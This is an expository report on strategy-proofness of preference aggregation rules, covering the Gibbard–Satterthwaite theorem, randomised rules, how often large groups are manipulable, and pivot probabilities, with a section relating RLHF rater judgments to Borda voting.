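# Strategy-proofness of aggregation rules for large groups of raters

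## What is strategy-proofness, and why can almost no rule have it?

A procedure for combining many people's preferences into one result is strategy-proof if no participant can ever get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. The idea comes from voting theory, and it applies wherever people's reports determine a result, such as in an election, a committee's choice of candidate, or the training of a language model on human judgments of its answers. In the 1970s, a philosopher and an economist proved that hardly any procedure is strategy-proof when three or more results are possible. Whether this matters in a group of thousands or millions is a separate question, because one report among a million rarely changes the result.

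### Raters, profiles and misreports

A *rater* is anyone who reports a preference to be aggregated. Political scientists say "voter", and machine-learning researchers say "annotator" or "labeler". Each of n raters reports a ranking of all q alternatives, without ties. A *profile* is the list of these rankings, one per rater. An *aggregation rule* turns a profile into one result. A *misreport* is a report that differs from the rater's true preference, made to improve the result for that rater.

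*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) gives the standard definition of strategy-proofness. A rule is manipulable if, at some profile, a rater can get a result they prefer by replacing their true ranking with another while everyone else's ranking stays the same. A rule is strategy-proof if no rater can do this at any profile.

This is a demanding standard, because a rule fails it if a rater can gain by misreporting in even one profile among billions, however unlikely that profile is. The definition also assumes that a manipulator knows what everyone else will report. Grossi concedes that this is unrealistic in general, though reasonable for a small committee or an election with good polls. He also defends it as a worst-case assumption, since nobody who designs a rule can tell in advance how much a manipulator will know.

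### Plurality, Borda and majority

Under *plurality*, each rater's first choice gets one point and the alternative with the most points wins. Plurality is a *scoring rule*, which means it gives points by position in each ranking and picks the alternative with the highest total. The *Borda* rule is a scoring rule that gives an alternative one point for every alternative a rater ranks below it, so with q alternatives, first place earns q − 1 points and last place earns none. *Anti-plurality* is a scoring rule that gives one point for every position except the last.

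The choice of points can change the winner. *Impartial-culture asymptotics*, by Pritchard and Wilson, gives an example with eight raters. Two rank the alternatives a b c, two rank them a c b, three rank them b c a, and one ranks them c a b. Borda picks a, while anti-plurality picks c, although only one rater puts c first.

With two alternatives, all of these rules reduce to simple majority, which is strategy-proof. A rater who prefers a to b can misreport only by naming b. That moves a vote from a to b, which can turn a win for a into a win for b but never the reverse. Grossi also shows that, for an odd number of raters, majority is the only strategy-proof rule for two alternatives that always names a single winner and treats all raters alike and both alternatives alike.

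The argument fails when there is a third alternative. Conitzer and Walsh's *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* gives about the smallest possible example, a plurality vote among three raters in which ties go to the alternative that comes first alphabetically.

| Rater | First choice | Honest report | Report after the misreport |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | a | a |
| 2 | b | b | b |
| 3 | c (then b, then a) | c | b |
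| **Winner** | | **a** | **b** |

If all three raters are honest, each alternative gets one point and the tie goes to a, which rater 3 likes least. Rater 3 cannot make their favourite win, but they can name their second choice, b, instead. Then b wins with two points, which rater 3 prefers to a winning.

The same thing happens in larger bodies. Grossi recounts a vote in the Roman senate in which 102 senators ranked the options a b c, 101 ranked them b a c, and 100 ranked them c b a. Pliny demanded a plurality vote, which a would have won if everyone had voted for their first choice. The 100 supporters of c ranked a last, so they voted for b, and b won. Two of them would have been enough to change the result, because a led b by a single vote. If a had led by forty votes, forty-one of them would have had to switch.

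Raters can manipulate Borda's rule in a different way. In another of Grossi's examples, with seven raters and five alternatives, e wins with 17 points. Two raters rank the alternatives a b c d e, so they get the result they like least. If one of them reports d a b c e instead, d gains three points and wins. The French Academy of Sciences tried Borda's rule and gave it up because of this weakness, to which Borda replied, "My scheme is intended for only honest men".

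Conitzer and Walsh argue that misreporting can make a widely liked alternative lose because nobody knows how widely liked it is. Raters only need to expect an alternative to do badly for it to do badly. The reports then leave no record of its real support, so raters enter the next vote with the same false belief. Conitzer and Walsh add that misreporting rewards the well informed at the expense of everyone else, and that it wastes effort even when all raters do it equally well. They are responding to the view that misreporting does little harm because, if the supporters of a hopeless candidate settle for their second choice, the winner may well be the one a runoff would have produced.

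### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

One might hope that a cleverer rule would avoid the problem. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that none does. The economist Mark Satterthwaite reached the same theorem independently, and published it in 1975 after circulating a working paper, *Strategy-Proofness and Arrow's Conditions* (1974). The theorem covers every aggregation rule that meets these conditions:

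- raters may report any ranking of the alternatives;
- the rule picks a single winner and makes no use of chance;
- at least three alternatives can win, each at some profile.

Any such rule is either manipulable or dictatorial. A rule is *dictatorial* if one fixed rater always gets their first choice among the alternatives that can win, whatever the others report. A dictatorship is strategy-proof because the dictator has no reason to lie and nobody else's report affects the outcome.

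The number of raters appears nowhere in the conditions. The theorem holds for three raters and for three hundred million.

Grossi's proof uses sets of raters who hold a veto. Call a set *blocking* if, for every pair of alternatives, whenever all its members rank one above the other, the lower one cannot win, whatever the other raters report. Grossi first shows that under a strategy-proof rule, a winning alternative x still wins if one rater moves it up in their ranking. Suppose instead that the winner changes to z. If the rater's first ranking has z above x, a person who truly holds that ranking gains by submitting the second. If it has x above z, so does the second ranking, and a person who truly holds the second gains by submitting the first. The rule is manipulable in both cases. Grossi uses similar arguments to show that if a rule is strategy-proof and every alternative can win, the set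 of all raters is blocking. Under such a rule, whenever the raters are divided into two groups, exactly one group is blocking.

The next step needs at least three alternatives. If two sets C and D are both blocking, then their overlap, the set of raters who belong to both, is blocking too. If it were not, everyone outside the overlap would form a blocking set. Let the raters in the overlap rank x y z, the rest of D y z x, the rest of C z x y, and everybody else z y x, with any further alternatives below these. All of C rank x above y, so y cannot win. All of D rank y above z, so z cannot win. Everyone outside the overlap ranks z above x, so x cannot win. No further alternative can win, because all raters prefer x, y and z to it. The rule would then have no winner, which contradicts the assumption that it always picks one.

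We can now find the dictator by repeatedly splitting a blocking set. Suppose we divide it into two parts. If the first part is not blocking, then the set of all raters outside it is. The second part is the overlap of that set with the original blocking set, so it is blocking too. At least one of the two parts is therefore blocking, and we can keep dividing the blocking part until one rater remains. This rater alone can veto every alternative except their own favourite, so their favourite always wins.

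Relaxing the theorem's conditions makes some strategy-proof rules possible. Majority voting is one, because it has only two possible results. If the alternatives lie on a line and raters prefer those closer to their favourite, choosing the median favourite is also strategy-proof. This case comes up again with numerical scores. Allowing ties is of limited help because most groups need one winner and, as Conitzer and Walsh point out, a rule combined with its tie-break is again a rule that the theorem covers.

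### Rules that use chance

The remaining way out is to use a randomised rule, which gives each alternative a probability of winning that depends on the profile. Whether a rater gains from a misreport then depends on how the rater compares gambles, which a ranking alone does not determine. Conitzer and Walsh take a rater who ranks a above b above c. With utilities of 3, 2 and 0, the rater prefers b for certain to a coin flip between a and c, which has an expected utility of 1.5. With utilities of 3, 1 and 0, the rater prefers the coin flip. Under the usual definition, therefore, a randomised rule is strategy-proof if honesty maximises expected utility for *every* set of utilities that fits the rater's ranking.

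Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, showed that every strategy-proof rule that uses chance is a lottery over two kinds of simpler rule. A *unilateral* rule lets only one rater's report affect the outcome, so drawing one ballot at random and adopting its first choice is a lottery over unilateral rules. A *duple* rule restricts the outcome to two fixed alternatives, so drawing two alternatives at random and holding a majority vote between them is a lottery over duple rules. Both lotteries are strategy-proof, and so is flipping a coin to decide which of them to use.

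A unilateral rule can select an alternative other than the chosen rater's favourite. *Weighted Voting Via No-Regret Learning* (2017) describes randomised scoring rules, under which an alternative wins with probability proportional to the points for its position in the ranking. If the ranking comes from a randomly drawn rater and the points are Borda points, each alternative's chance of winning is proportional to its Borda total, and honesty is optimal. The drawback is that an alternative everyone ranks first can lose. If first, second and third place earn 2, 1 and 0 points, and every rater ranks a above b above c, b still wins one time in three.

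Gibbard, who credits the observation to the economist Hugo Sonnenschein, showed that with at least three alternatives, the only strategy-proof rules that never pick an alternative everyone ranks below some other one are lotteries over dictatorships. The lottery that treats all raters equally is *random dictatorship*, which draws one rater at random, each with the same chance, and adopts that rater's first choice. An alternative that is the favourite of 1% of raters therefore has a 1% chance of winning, however much the others dislike it and however many raters there are.

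Random dictatorship also never chooses a compromise that is nobody's favourite. Suppose two raters have different favourites, each worth 1 to the rater who prefers it and 0 to the other, and a middle option is worth 0.9 to both. The lottery gives each rater an expected value of 0.5, while the middle option would give both 0.9 for certain. Few organisations would make an important decision by drawing a single ballot. Gibbard judged any mixture of unilateral and duple rules "grossly defective" as a way of making community decisions. Conitzer and Walsh are milder, calling some of them "perhaps not entirely unreasonable".

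### Raters who train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for steering a language model after its initial training on text. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. Raters see a prompt and two candidate responses, y and y′, and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these marks to fit a *reward model*, a function r that assigns each response a number. They usually use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that a rater prefers y to y′ is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))). Equal rewards give a probability of 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives about 73 per cent, and a gap of 2 about 88 per cent. The developers choose the rewards that make the observed marks most probable. They then train the language model, called the *policy*, to produce responses with high reward, subject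 to a penalty for differing too much from the model they started with. When the penalty is weak, even a small gap in reward can change the policy a great deal.

If raters differed only by slips of attention, r would estimate a judgment they all share. When they really disagree, r still gives each response a single number, so fitting it settles the disagreement much as a voting rule would. Halpern and colleagues show that, for one prompt with unlimited comparisons and a reward model free to give any response any number, the fitted rewards rank responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is the probability that a random rater prefers it to a randomly drawn candidate. An RLHF rater is therefore something like a Borda voter who compares only a few of the candidates. Such a rater may have a voter's motive to misreport, for instance by marking down a strong rival to the style of answer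 they want the finished model to give. The likeness is imperfect because real reward models have to generalise from a small sample of comparisons to prompts and responses that no rater has seen.

### The hope that large numbers help

By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, every rule that people would want to use has some profile at which a rater gains by misreporting. Economists soon began to study how often such profiles occur. Pazner and Wesley (1975) examined plurality in *Cheatproofness Properties of the Plurality Rule in Large Societies*. Baharad and Neeman later extended this work to scoring rules in general and concluded that the scope for manipulating them falls to zero as the group grows.

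The theorem may matter little in practice when the group is large. In a plurality vote among a million people, one report changes the winner only if the two leading alternatives are tied or a single vote apart. A rater who thinks this very unlikely has little to gain from a misreport, and working out a good one takes effort. Large groups might reduce the problem in three ways, and one can hold without the others. Profiles that reward a misreport might become rare. The gain that an uncertain rater expects might become too small to justify the effort. Or the result might stay close to the honest one even if everybody misreports at once. Someone training a model on a million comparisons would most like to know whether this last possibility holds.

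## How often can one rater change the result by misreporting?

The usual measure is a rule's *manipulable share*, the proportion of profiles at which at least one rater can gain by misreporting while everyone else reports honestly. Veselova (2012) calls it the Nitzan–Kelly index. Most of the research assumes an *impartial culture*, in which each rater's ranking is drawn independently and uniformly from all possible rankings. Every profile is then equally likely, so the manipulable share is also the probability that some rater can gain by misreporting at a randomly drawn profile.

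In the three-rater plurality vote described earlier, with ties broken alphabetically, each rater has six possible rankings, which makes 216 profiles. A misreport can help only if the three raters have three different favourites, which happens in 48 profiles. Alternative a then wins the tie. The supporter of b gains by naming c if they rank c above a, and the supporter of c gains by naming b if they rank b above a. At least one of these conditions holds in 36 of the 48 profiles, so a rater can gain by misreporting in 36 of the 216 profiles, or about 17 per cent.

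### Plurality in a large group

With more raters, how often one rater can change the result by misreporting depends on how often the vote is close. The calculation below is for plurality with three alternatives, an impartial culture and alphabetical tie-breaking.

The margin is the number of raters who name a minus the number who name b. Each rater adds 1, −1 or 0 to it, with probability 1/3 each, so its variance is 2/3 for one rater and 2n/3 for n raters. In a large group the margin roughly follows a normal distribution with mean zero, so the chance that it is exactly zero is about 1/√(2π × 2n/3), or 0.489/√n. A margin of exactly one vote has almost the same chance.

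A close race between a and b matters only if c is behind both. By symmetry, c is behind about half the time, so the probability of a close race that matters is about 0.244/√n.

A supporter of c can change the winner by misreporting when a and b are tied or when b leads a by one vote. Ties go to a, so in the first case a supporter of c who prefers b to a can make b win by voting for b. In the second, a supporter of c who prefers a to b can vote for a and create a tie, which a wins. If a leads by one vote, an extra vote for b only creates a tie, so a still wins. In a large group, some supporter of c almost certainly has the required preference.

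Each of the three pairs of alternatives has two such margins, so the manipulable share is about 6 × 0.244/√n, or 1.47/√n. That is roughly 15 per cent for 100 raters, 1.5 per cent for 10,000 and 0.15 per cent for a million. Halving the share requires four times as many raters.

For 100 raters, an exact count gives 13.9 per cent and the formula gives 14.7 per cent. The formula is poor for ten raters, giving 46 per cent when the exact share is 28 per cent. The exact share rises from 17 per cent with three raters to 28 per cent with ten, before it begins to fall.

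The share counts profiles at which at least one rater can gain, and at those profiles many raters usually can. In a close race, about a third of the raters support the third alternative, and half of those prefer the narrowly losing alternative to the winning one. So about a sixth of the group could gain, each by acting alone. With 10,000 raters, a given rater can gain at about 0.24 per cent of profiles, but the average number of raters who can gain, across all profiles, is about 24. This average grows in proportion to √n even as the share shrinks.

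### Other voting rules

The same rate holds well beyond plurality with three alternatives. Pazner and Wesley showed in the 1970s that the manipulable share of plurality tends to zero. In *On Asymptotic Strategy-Proofness of Classical Social Choice Rules*, Slinko (2000) found that the share is at most of order 1/√n for all the classical rules. In *On asymptotic strategy-proofness of the plurality and the run-off rules*, Slinko (2002) proved that for any fixed number of alternatives, the share for plurality lies between two const
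multiples of 1/√n when n is large. For the run-off rule, he proved only the upper bound.

*The asymptotic strategyproofness of scoring and Condorcet consistent rules* (Baharad and Neeman, 2002) gives a short proof for scoring rules. The difference between two alternatives' totals is a sum of n contributions, one from each rater and each with mean zero, so it spreads over a range proportional to √n. One rater can shift the difference by at most a fixed number of points, and can therefore reverse the order of the two alternatives only when the difference falls in a window of fixed width. The chance of this shrinks like 1/√n. If k raters act together, the window is k times as wide, so for a coalition of any fixed size the chance shrinks at the same rate.

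This proof allows each rater's ranking to be correlated with those of their neighbours in the list, provided that the correlation fades quickly with distance and that each rater, taken alone, is still equally likely to hold any ranking. This would cover friends who influence each other, but not a whole population that reads the same news, because correlations there do not fade with distance.

For the Borda rule with three alternatives, Baharad and Neeman calculated a share of 22.5 per cent for n = 6, 16.5 per cent for n = 10, 10.1 per cent for n = 30 and 7.9 per cent for n = 50. They used the margin between one pair of alternatives without checking that the pair was in the lead, so these figures are not comparable with the plurality shares above. The figures fall at about the expected rate as n grows. At n = 6 the figure rises slightly with more alternatives, to 25.1 per cent for four and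 27.0 per cent for five.

### A rule that large numbers do not help

Some rules stay manipulable however many raters there are. Baharad and Neeman constructed one that is *Condorcet consistent*, meaning it picks the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. A Condorcet winner is an alternative that a majority prefers to each of the others. There may be none, because majorities can prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. With three alternatives and an odd number of raters, the share of profiles with no Condorcet winner approaches about 8.8 per cent as the number of raters grows.

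Their rule settles such cycles by parity, picking a if an even number of raters put a first and b if the number is odd. Suppose that a wins and one rater's true ranking is b, c, a. By moving a from last place to first, this rater makes the count odd, and b wins. If b wins instead, a rater whose true ranking is c, a, b can make a win by moving it to first place. In a large group, the majorities behind a cycle are nearly always too big for one misreport to break the cycle. The manipulable share therefore never falls below about 8.8 per cent.

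Nobody would adopt the parity rule, but it shows that the 1/√n results depend on one report mattering only near a tie. This holds under a scoring rule, and ties become rare as the number of raters grows. Under the parity rule, one report matters at every profile with a cycle, and these do not become rare. More sensible ways of settling a cycle avoid this problem. Copeland's rule, for example, gives each alternative a point for every rival it beats by majority and subtracts one for every rival that beats it. One report can change these points only if some majority is within a vote or so of a tie, so the manipulable share again tends to zero.

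### Why the share cannot vanish much faster

Unless a rule is already close to a strategy-proof one, its manipulable share under an impartial culture cannot fall so fast that even a small group could ignore it. Several theorems, known as quantitative versions of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, prove this. Each uses a distance δ, the smallest proportion of profiles at which the winner would have to change to turn the rule into one of a listed set of simple rules, such as dictatorships.

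In *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) draw a random profile, replace one rater's ranking with another random ranking, and ask how likely that rater is to gain. The sum of these probabilities over all n raters is at least a constant times δ⁶, where δ is the rule's distance from dictatorships and from rules with only two possible results. At least one rater's probability is no smaller than the average, so the manipulable share is at least a constant times δ⁶/n. The constant is extremely small. If the rule treats all alternatives alike (neutrality), δ² replaces δ⁶ and the constant is of reasonable size.

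In *The Geometry of Manipulation*, Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel extended the idea to neutral rules with four or more alternatives. They proved that the share is at least δ²/(10⁴n³q³⁰), where δ is now the distance from dictatorships alone. Neutrality is an awkward assumption because a fixed tie-break violates it, as does any restriction on which results are allowed, such as a child-safety filter on search results. Mossel and Rácz (2011) removed the assumption in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, but their bound is weaker, at δ¹⁵/(10³⁹n⁶⁷q¹⁶⁶).

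These numbers are far too small to be used to estimate how often a real vote is manipulable. For a thousand raters and four alternatives, the bound of Mossel and Rácz is below 10⁻³³⁹, and they say that it is not tight. The bound matters because it is an inverse power of n, and any inverse power, however high, eventually shrinks more slowly than an exponential such as 2⁻ⁿ. So no rule can have an exponentially small manipulable share while staying a fixed distance from the strategy-proof rules.

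Part of the reason is that replacing one rater's ranking with a random one changes the winner with a probability that is small but not exponentially small in the number of raters, n. To see this, take two independent random profiles and turn the first into the second by replacing one rater's ranking at a time. If three alternatives are equally likely to win, the two profiles have different winners with probability 2/3. Whenever the winners differ, at least one of the n replacements must have changed the winner, so on average a replacement changes the winner with probability at least 2/(3n).

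In majority voting between two alternatives, a rater can sometimes change the winner by misreporting but can never gain from it. Isaksson and colleagues therefore looked for places where profiles with three different winners lie close together. Around such a place, the original Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees that some rater can gain by misreporting. Most of their proof shows that these places lead to many different manipulable profiles rather than repeatedly to the same few.

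The condition on distance is necessary. For example, a rule could adopt the first rater's favourite unless all the other raters agree on a different one. This rule is manipulable and not quite a dictatorship, but a misreport can help only when the other raters are unanimous or one report short of unanimity, and the chance of that falls exponentially with n.

### When there is a clear favourite

Few real groups resemble an impartial culture, in which every alternative is equally popular. Suppose instead that each rater independently names a with probability 45 per cent, b with 35 per cent and c with 20 per cent. The expected lead of a over b is n/10 votes, while chance moves the lead by an amount of order √n. A misreport can work only if chance removes almost the whole lead.

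Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent quantities is likely to stray from its mean, bounds the probability of this at about e^(−n/200). The probability is therefore under 1 per cent with 1,000 raters and below 10⁻²¹ with 10,000. If the three alternatives are equally popular, the manipulable share with 10,000 raters is 1.5 per cent. Friedgut and colleagues point out that no lower bound could hold for every distribution, because some distributions produce only non-manipulable profiles.

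This calculation takes the popularity of each alternative as known. Another common model, the *impartial anonymous culture*, makes every tally equally likely, where a tally records how many raters hold each ranking. Baharad and Neeman describe a way to generate it using an urn that starts with one ball for each possible ranking. Each rater in turn draws a ball to get a ranking, then returns it with another ball for the same ranking. Each draw makes that ranking more likely in later draws, so most groups end up with a clear favourite, but it isn't known beforehand which. Margins now spread over a range of order n instead of √n, and exact ties are correspondingly rarer. *On Asymptotic Coalitional Strategy-Proofness of Social Choice Rules under the IAC Assumption* (Slinko, 2002) showed that for scoring rules and multistage elimination rules, the proportion of tallies that one rater can manipulate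 is below a constant divided by n.

The rate therefore depends heavily on what one assumes about the group. In *The Impact of a Coalition*, Xia (2022) considers the worst case. An imaginary adversary picks a distribution for each rater from a given set, aiming to make a successful misreport as likely as possible. Each rater's ranking is then drawn independently from the distribution chosen for that rater. The main restriction is that every ranking must have some minimum probability under every distribution in the set.

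One of Xia's examples has two distributions over rankings of three alternatives. Under the first, *a* averages 1/6 of a Borda point more than *b*, and *b* averages 1/6 more than *c*. The second reverses this. If all raters come from the first, *a* is a clear favourite and the chance of a useful misreport is exponentially small. If half come from each, all three alternatives are level on average and the chance is of order 1/√n, so the adversary mixes the two. A group split equally between two opposed camps is as manipulable, up to a constant factor, as a group with no leanings.

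Xia proved that the adversary can never do better than order 1/√n against *generalised scoring rules*, which depend only on which side of certain fixed boundaries the tally falls. The class includes all scoring rules, Copeland's rule and single transferable vote, but not the parity rule. For these rules, the impartial culture is about the worst case that independent raters can produce, although critics have long called it unrealistic.

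For most rules, earlier estimates left a wide gap between an upper limit of order 1/√n and a lower limit of order 1/n⁶⁷. Xia also showed that under an impartial culture the share is of order 1/√n for every scoring rule with whole-number points, for single transferable vote and for several rules based on majority comparisons. These results concern a fixed number of alternatives, and the constants in them may grow exponentially with that number.

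These results depend on the raters' rankings being independent. In a second version of the model, another adversary sees the rankings and changes a small fixed proportion of them before anyone tries to misreport. The chance that one rater can gain by misreporting then no longer tends to zero. With a million raters and three equally popular alternatives, the typical margin between two of them under plurality is about 800 votes. Changing one report in a thousand can shift that margin by 2,000, enough to turn a typical profile into a near tie. If the favourite's expected lead is too large for the changed reports to cancel, the chance stays exponentially small.

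Xia introduced this second adversary to represent correlations among raters, but it is a worst case, since real correlations may well push the result away from a tie. Still, a large number of raters is little protection on its own if a small part of the group moves together and the race is otherwise even. This report later considers what a group can achieve by coordinating deliberately.

### When there are many alternatives

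The results so far keep q, the number of alternatives, fixed while n grows. In *Asymptotic collusion-proofness of voting rules*, Dey and Narahari (2013) instead fixed the number of raters and let the number of alternatives grow without limit. They also called a profile manipulable if a *new* rater who joins the group could gain by misreporting, for at least one true ranking the newcomer might have. This condition is easier to satisfy than the usual one, which counts only the raters already present and the preferences they actually hold.

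On this definition, the manipulable share of the Borda rule under an impartial culture tends to 1. A newcomer's ballot can separate two alternatives by up to q − 1 points, so it can usually overturn a lead of fewer than q points. Dey and Narahari show that with enough alternatives, there are almost certainly at least two that every rater places close to the top. These all have totals near the maximum, as does the winner, so the winner leads by fewer than q points.

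Under plurality, how often one rater can gain by misreporting depends on how ties are broken. When there are far more alternatives than raters, nearly all raters name different favourites, and many alternatives are tied on one vote. If ties are broken in the newcomer's favour, the newcomer can make their own favourite win by naming it, so the share of cases in which misreporting helps tends to zero. If ties are broken against the newcomer, a vote for an alternative that nobody else has named is wasted. The newcomer does better to name one that already has a vote, so the share tends to 1. Rules in which each rater approves two or more alternatives, but only a tiny fraction of the total, are also manipulable in the limit.

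This could matter for language models, because a prompt has practically unlimited possible responses and developers may collect only a few judgments on each. An idealised reward model ranks those responses as the Borda rule would, and Borda is the rule whose share tends to 1.

The number of alternatives needed may be enormous, however. Dey and Narahari's proof guarantees a share of about 96 per cent once the number of alternatives, q, exceeds roughly 5nⁿ, where n is the number of raters. That is 135 alternatives for three raters and 50 billion for ten. The true share may rise much sooner, but the proof does not establish when. RLHF raters also compare only a few responses at a time, so a single misreport cannot move a response past billions of others. The closest match to the theorem is a small panel whose members each rank a long list of candidate responses in full. With a panel of three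 and a few hundred candidates, a newcomer with the right preferences can almost always gain by misreporting under the Borda rule.

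## When the chance of mattering is tiny, is honesty the best report?

The manipulable share doesn't reflect how little raters know about each other's reports. In a large group they have to guess, and the same misreport may help at some profiles, hurt at others and make no difference at the rest. A rater's *expected gain* from a misreport is the average change in their utility over the profiles they consider possible, weighted by how likely they think each one is. It depends on how likely the rater is to be *pivotal*, meaning that their report changes the result, and on how much they care about the change. It also depends on whether they can predict the direction of the change.

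### Voting for a second choice

Suppose n raters hold a plurality vote in which a coin flip settles ties. One rater ranks c first, a second and b third, and believes that each of the others will independently vote for a or b with probability 1/2 each. If so, c cannot win, and an honest vote for c achieves nothing.

A vote for a can change the result only when the other raters are almost evenly split. If the number of other raters is even, they may tie, and the extra vote turns a coin flip into a certain win for a. If the number is odd, b may lead by one vote, and the extra vote turns a certain loss for a into a coin flip. Either way, a's chance of winning rises by one half. The probability of such a split is about √(2/(πn)), so the expected gain is about half that probability times the difference in utility between a and b.

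With 10,000 raters, the probability is about 0.008 and the gain is about 0.004 times the utility difference. If the rater would pay $100 to have a win instead of b, the misreport is worth 40 cents with 10,000 raters and 4 cents with a million. The gain and the manipulable share both shrink like 1/√n because they depend on near ties.

The gain depends heavily on the 50 per cent figure. If the rater believes instead that each of the others names a with probability 51 per cent, the probability of a near tie is multiplied by about e^(−n/5,000). This hardly matters for a thousand raters but reduces the gain to practically nothing for a million.

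A rater who is unsure how popular a is will reach a third answer. Suppose the rater thinks a's support is equally likely to be anywhere from 46 to 56 per cent. The count of votes for a then spreads almost evenly over about n/10 whole numbers, so any one count near the middle has a probability of about 10/n. The expected gain is half of this, or 5/n, which the table gives as a fraction of the utility difference between a and b.

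| Raters | Support for a known to be 50% | Support known to be 51% | Support between 46% and 56% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 100,000 | 0.0013 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 0.00005 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0004 | 5 × 10⁻⁹¹ | 0.000005 |

Chamberlain and Rothschild (1981) established the 1/n rate for uncertain support in *A note on the probability of casting a decisive vote*. If f is the probability density of the rater's belief about a's support, the chance of a tie is about f(1/2)/n. If every level of support from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely, so is every possible number of supporters among the n − 1 other raters, and the chance of a tie is exactly 1/n when n − 1 is even. This is the earlier urn model with two alternatives.

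### Which belief is reasonable?

The three columns differ in what the rater is uncertain about. Usher (2011), in *Three Stories about the Chance of Casting a Pivotal Vote*, distinguishes randomness that affects each voter separately, like draws from an urn with known proportions, from a shock that shifts everyone's support together. The first kind largely cancels out in a big group, but a common shock, such as a scandal on the eve of a vote, does not cancel out however many people vote.

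The second column therefore requires remarkable confidence. A rater who holds that belief in a group of a million considers a tie ten billion times less likely than picking one particular atom at random from the observable universe. Few people know the support for anything to within a percentage point. Election records also support the slower rate. *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote* reports that one-vote margins become rarer in inverse proportion to the size of the election, except among the smallest American elections, where they become more frequent as size increases.

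An argument by the philosopher Toby Ord, reproduced in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), gives a lower bound on the chance of a tie. It assumes only that the rater's belief about a's share of the vote has a single peak. Suppose a is the favourite and the peak lies above 50 per cent. The density f then rises from 0 to 50 per cent, so it is never higher than f(1/2) in that range. The probability that b wins is the area under this part of the curve, which is at most half of f(1/2). So f(1/2) is at least twice b's chance of winning. If b has a 10 per cent chance, a tie has a probability of at least about 0.2/n. The same bound holds if the peak lies below 50 per cent.

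All these figures hold the rater's stake in the result fixed as the group grows, which is reasonable for someone who cares only about their own benefit. A rater who cares about everyone the result affects may have a stake that grows with n, and Ord points out in his post that this can offset a chance that shrinks like 1/n. Suppose the rater thinks that a is better than b by one dollar for each of n people, and is unsure of a's support as in the last column. The misreport is then worth about five dollars in total, whether the group has a thousand people or a million. *Altruism and Voting* uses concern for others to explain why so many people vote at all, and the same concern could lead a committed rater to misreport.

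### Strategy-proofness in the large

Economists who design auctions and school-admission systems have a standard based on expected gain. *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2017) relaxes ordinary strategy-proofness in two ways. First, honesty need only be nearly optimal, as long as the most a participant could gain by misreporting shrinks to zero as the group grows. Second, this need only hold on average, for a participant who believes that the others' reports are independent draws from one distribution, rather than for every possible combination of reports.

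Let t be a participant's true preference, t′ any other report, and m the distribution from which the participant believes the others' reports come. Write φⁿ(t′, m) for the lottery over outcomes that the participant faces after reporting t′ in a group of n, and u for the participant's utility, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A procedure is *strategy-proof in the large* if, for every m that gives each possible report a positive probability and for every ε > 0, the following holds for all t and t′ once n is large enough:

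u[φⁿ(t, m)] ≥ u[φⁿ(t′, m)] − ε

The required n may depend on m and ε. If honesty is nearly optimal under each of a finite list of distributions, it is nearly optimal under any mixture of them, so the standard also covers many cases in which the participant is unsure which m is correct.

Two ways of selling government bonds show what the standard rules out. In a *pay-as-bid* auction, the highest bids win and each winner pays what they bid. Suppose a bidder values a bond at $100 and expects the lowest winning bid to be about $90. In a large auction, bidding $91 will almost certainly win the bond and saves $9 compared with an honest bid. Pay-as-bid auctions fail the standard because this saving is the same with ten thousand bidders as with a hundred, and finding it takes only a rough idea of the going price.

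In a *uniform-price* auction, the same bids win but all winners pay the same market-clearing price. Shading a bid helps only if it moves that price, and one bidder among many is unlikely to move it, so these auctions pass even though they are not strategy-proof. Azevedo and Budish give an example in which the seller offers two bonds per bidder and everyone else asks for exactly two at $100. If the remaining bidder asks for one bond instead of two, a bond goes unsold and the price falls from $100 to zero, no matter how many bidders there are. A bidder who knew the other bids could exploit this, but for one with only a general idea of the demand, such an exact balance is too unlikely to be worth planning for.

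The distinction matches what bidders do. In the studies that Azevedo and Budish review, bidders shade their bids considerably in pay-as-bid auctions but negligibly in uniform-price auctions, even with as few as 13 bidders. The Wharton business school used the same reasoning when it introduced a system for allocating course places at computed prices, telling students in its training manual, "You cannot influence the clearing price (you are only one of 1600 students)".

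### Why every anonymous voting rule passes

A vote differs from an auction because all raters get the same result. The *Appendix to "Strategy-Proofness in the Large"* (Azevedo and Budish, 2018) splits the expected gain from reporting t′ instead of t into two parts. The first is the gain from receiving the outcome of someone who reported t′, with the tally of all reports held fixed. This part is large in a pay-as-bid auction, because a lower winning bid gets the same bond for less money, but it is zero in a vote.

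The second part is what the participant gains by changing the tally. Suppose there are only two possible reports, a and b. The number of other raters who name a follows a binomial distribution, whose probabilities rise to a single peak and then fall. Naming a instead of b shifts the distribution of the tally up by one. This changes the probability that the tally lands in any given set by at most the peak probability, because the increases between neighbouring probabilities add up to the peak. If each of the others names a with probability 1/2, the peak is about √(2/(πn)), or 0.008 for 10,000 raters.

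An *anonymous* rule treats all raters alike, so it depends only on the tally. Under any such rule, this rater can therefore raise the probability of any result by at most 0.008.

Rankings of three or more alternatives allow more possible reports, but a similar argument works. A given tally may be more likely if the rater reports t′ than if they report t. The ratio of the two probabilities is

(share of t′ in the tally ÷ its expected share) ÷ (share of t in the tally ÷ its expected share).

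Suppose there are 10,000 raters and each of two rankings has an expected share of 25 per cent. A tally with 2,550 reports of the first ranking and 2,460 of the second is only about 3.7 per cent more likely if the rater submits the first ranking than if they submit the second. The ratio of these two probabilities is far from 1 only when the shares are far from what the rater expects, which is very unlikely by Hoeffding's inequality. Azevedo and Budish conclude that, as the number of raters n grows, one report's effect on the distribution of tallies shrinks barely more slowly than 1/√n, so the expected gain from misreporting shrinks at this rate too.

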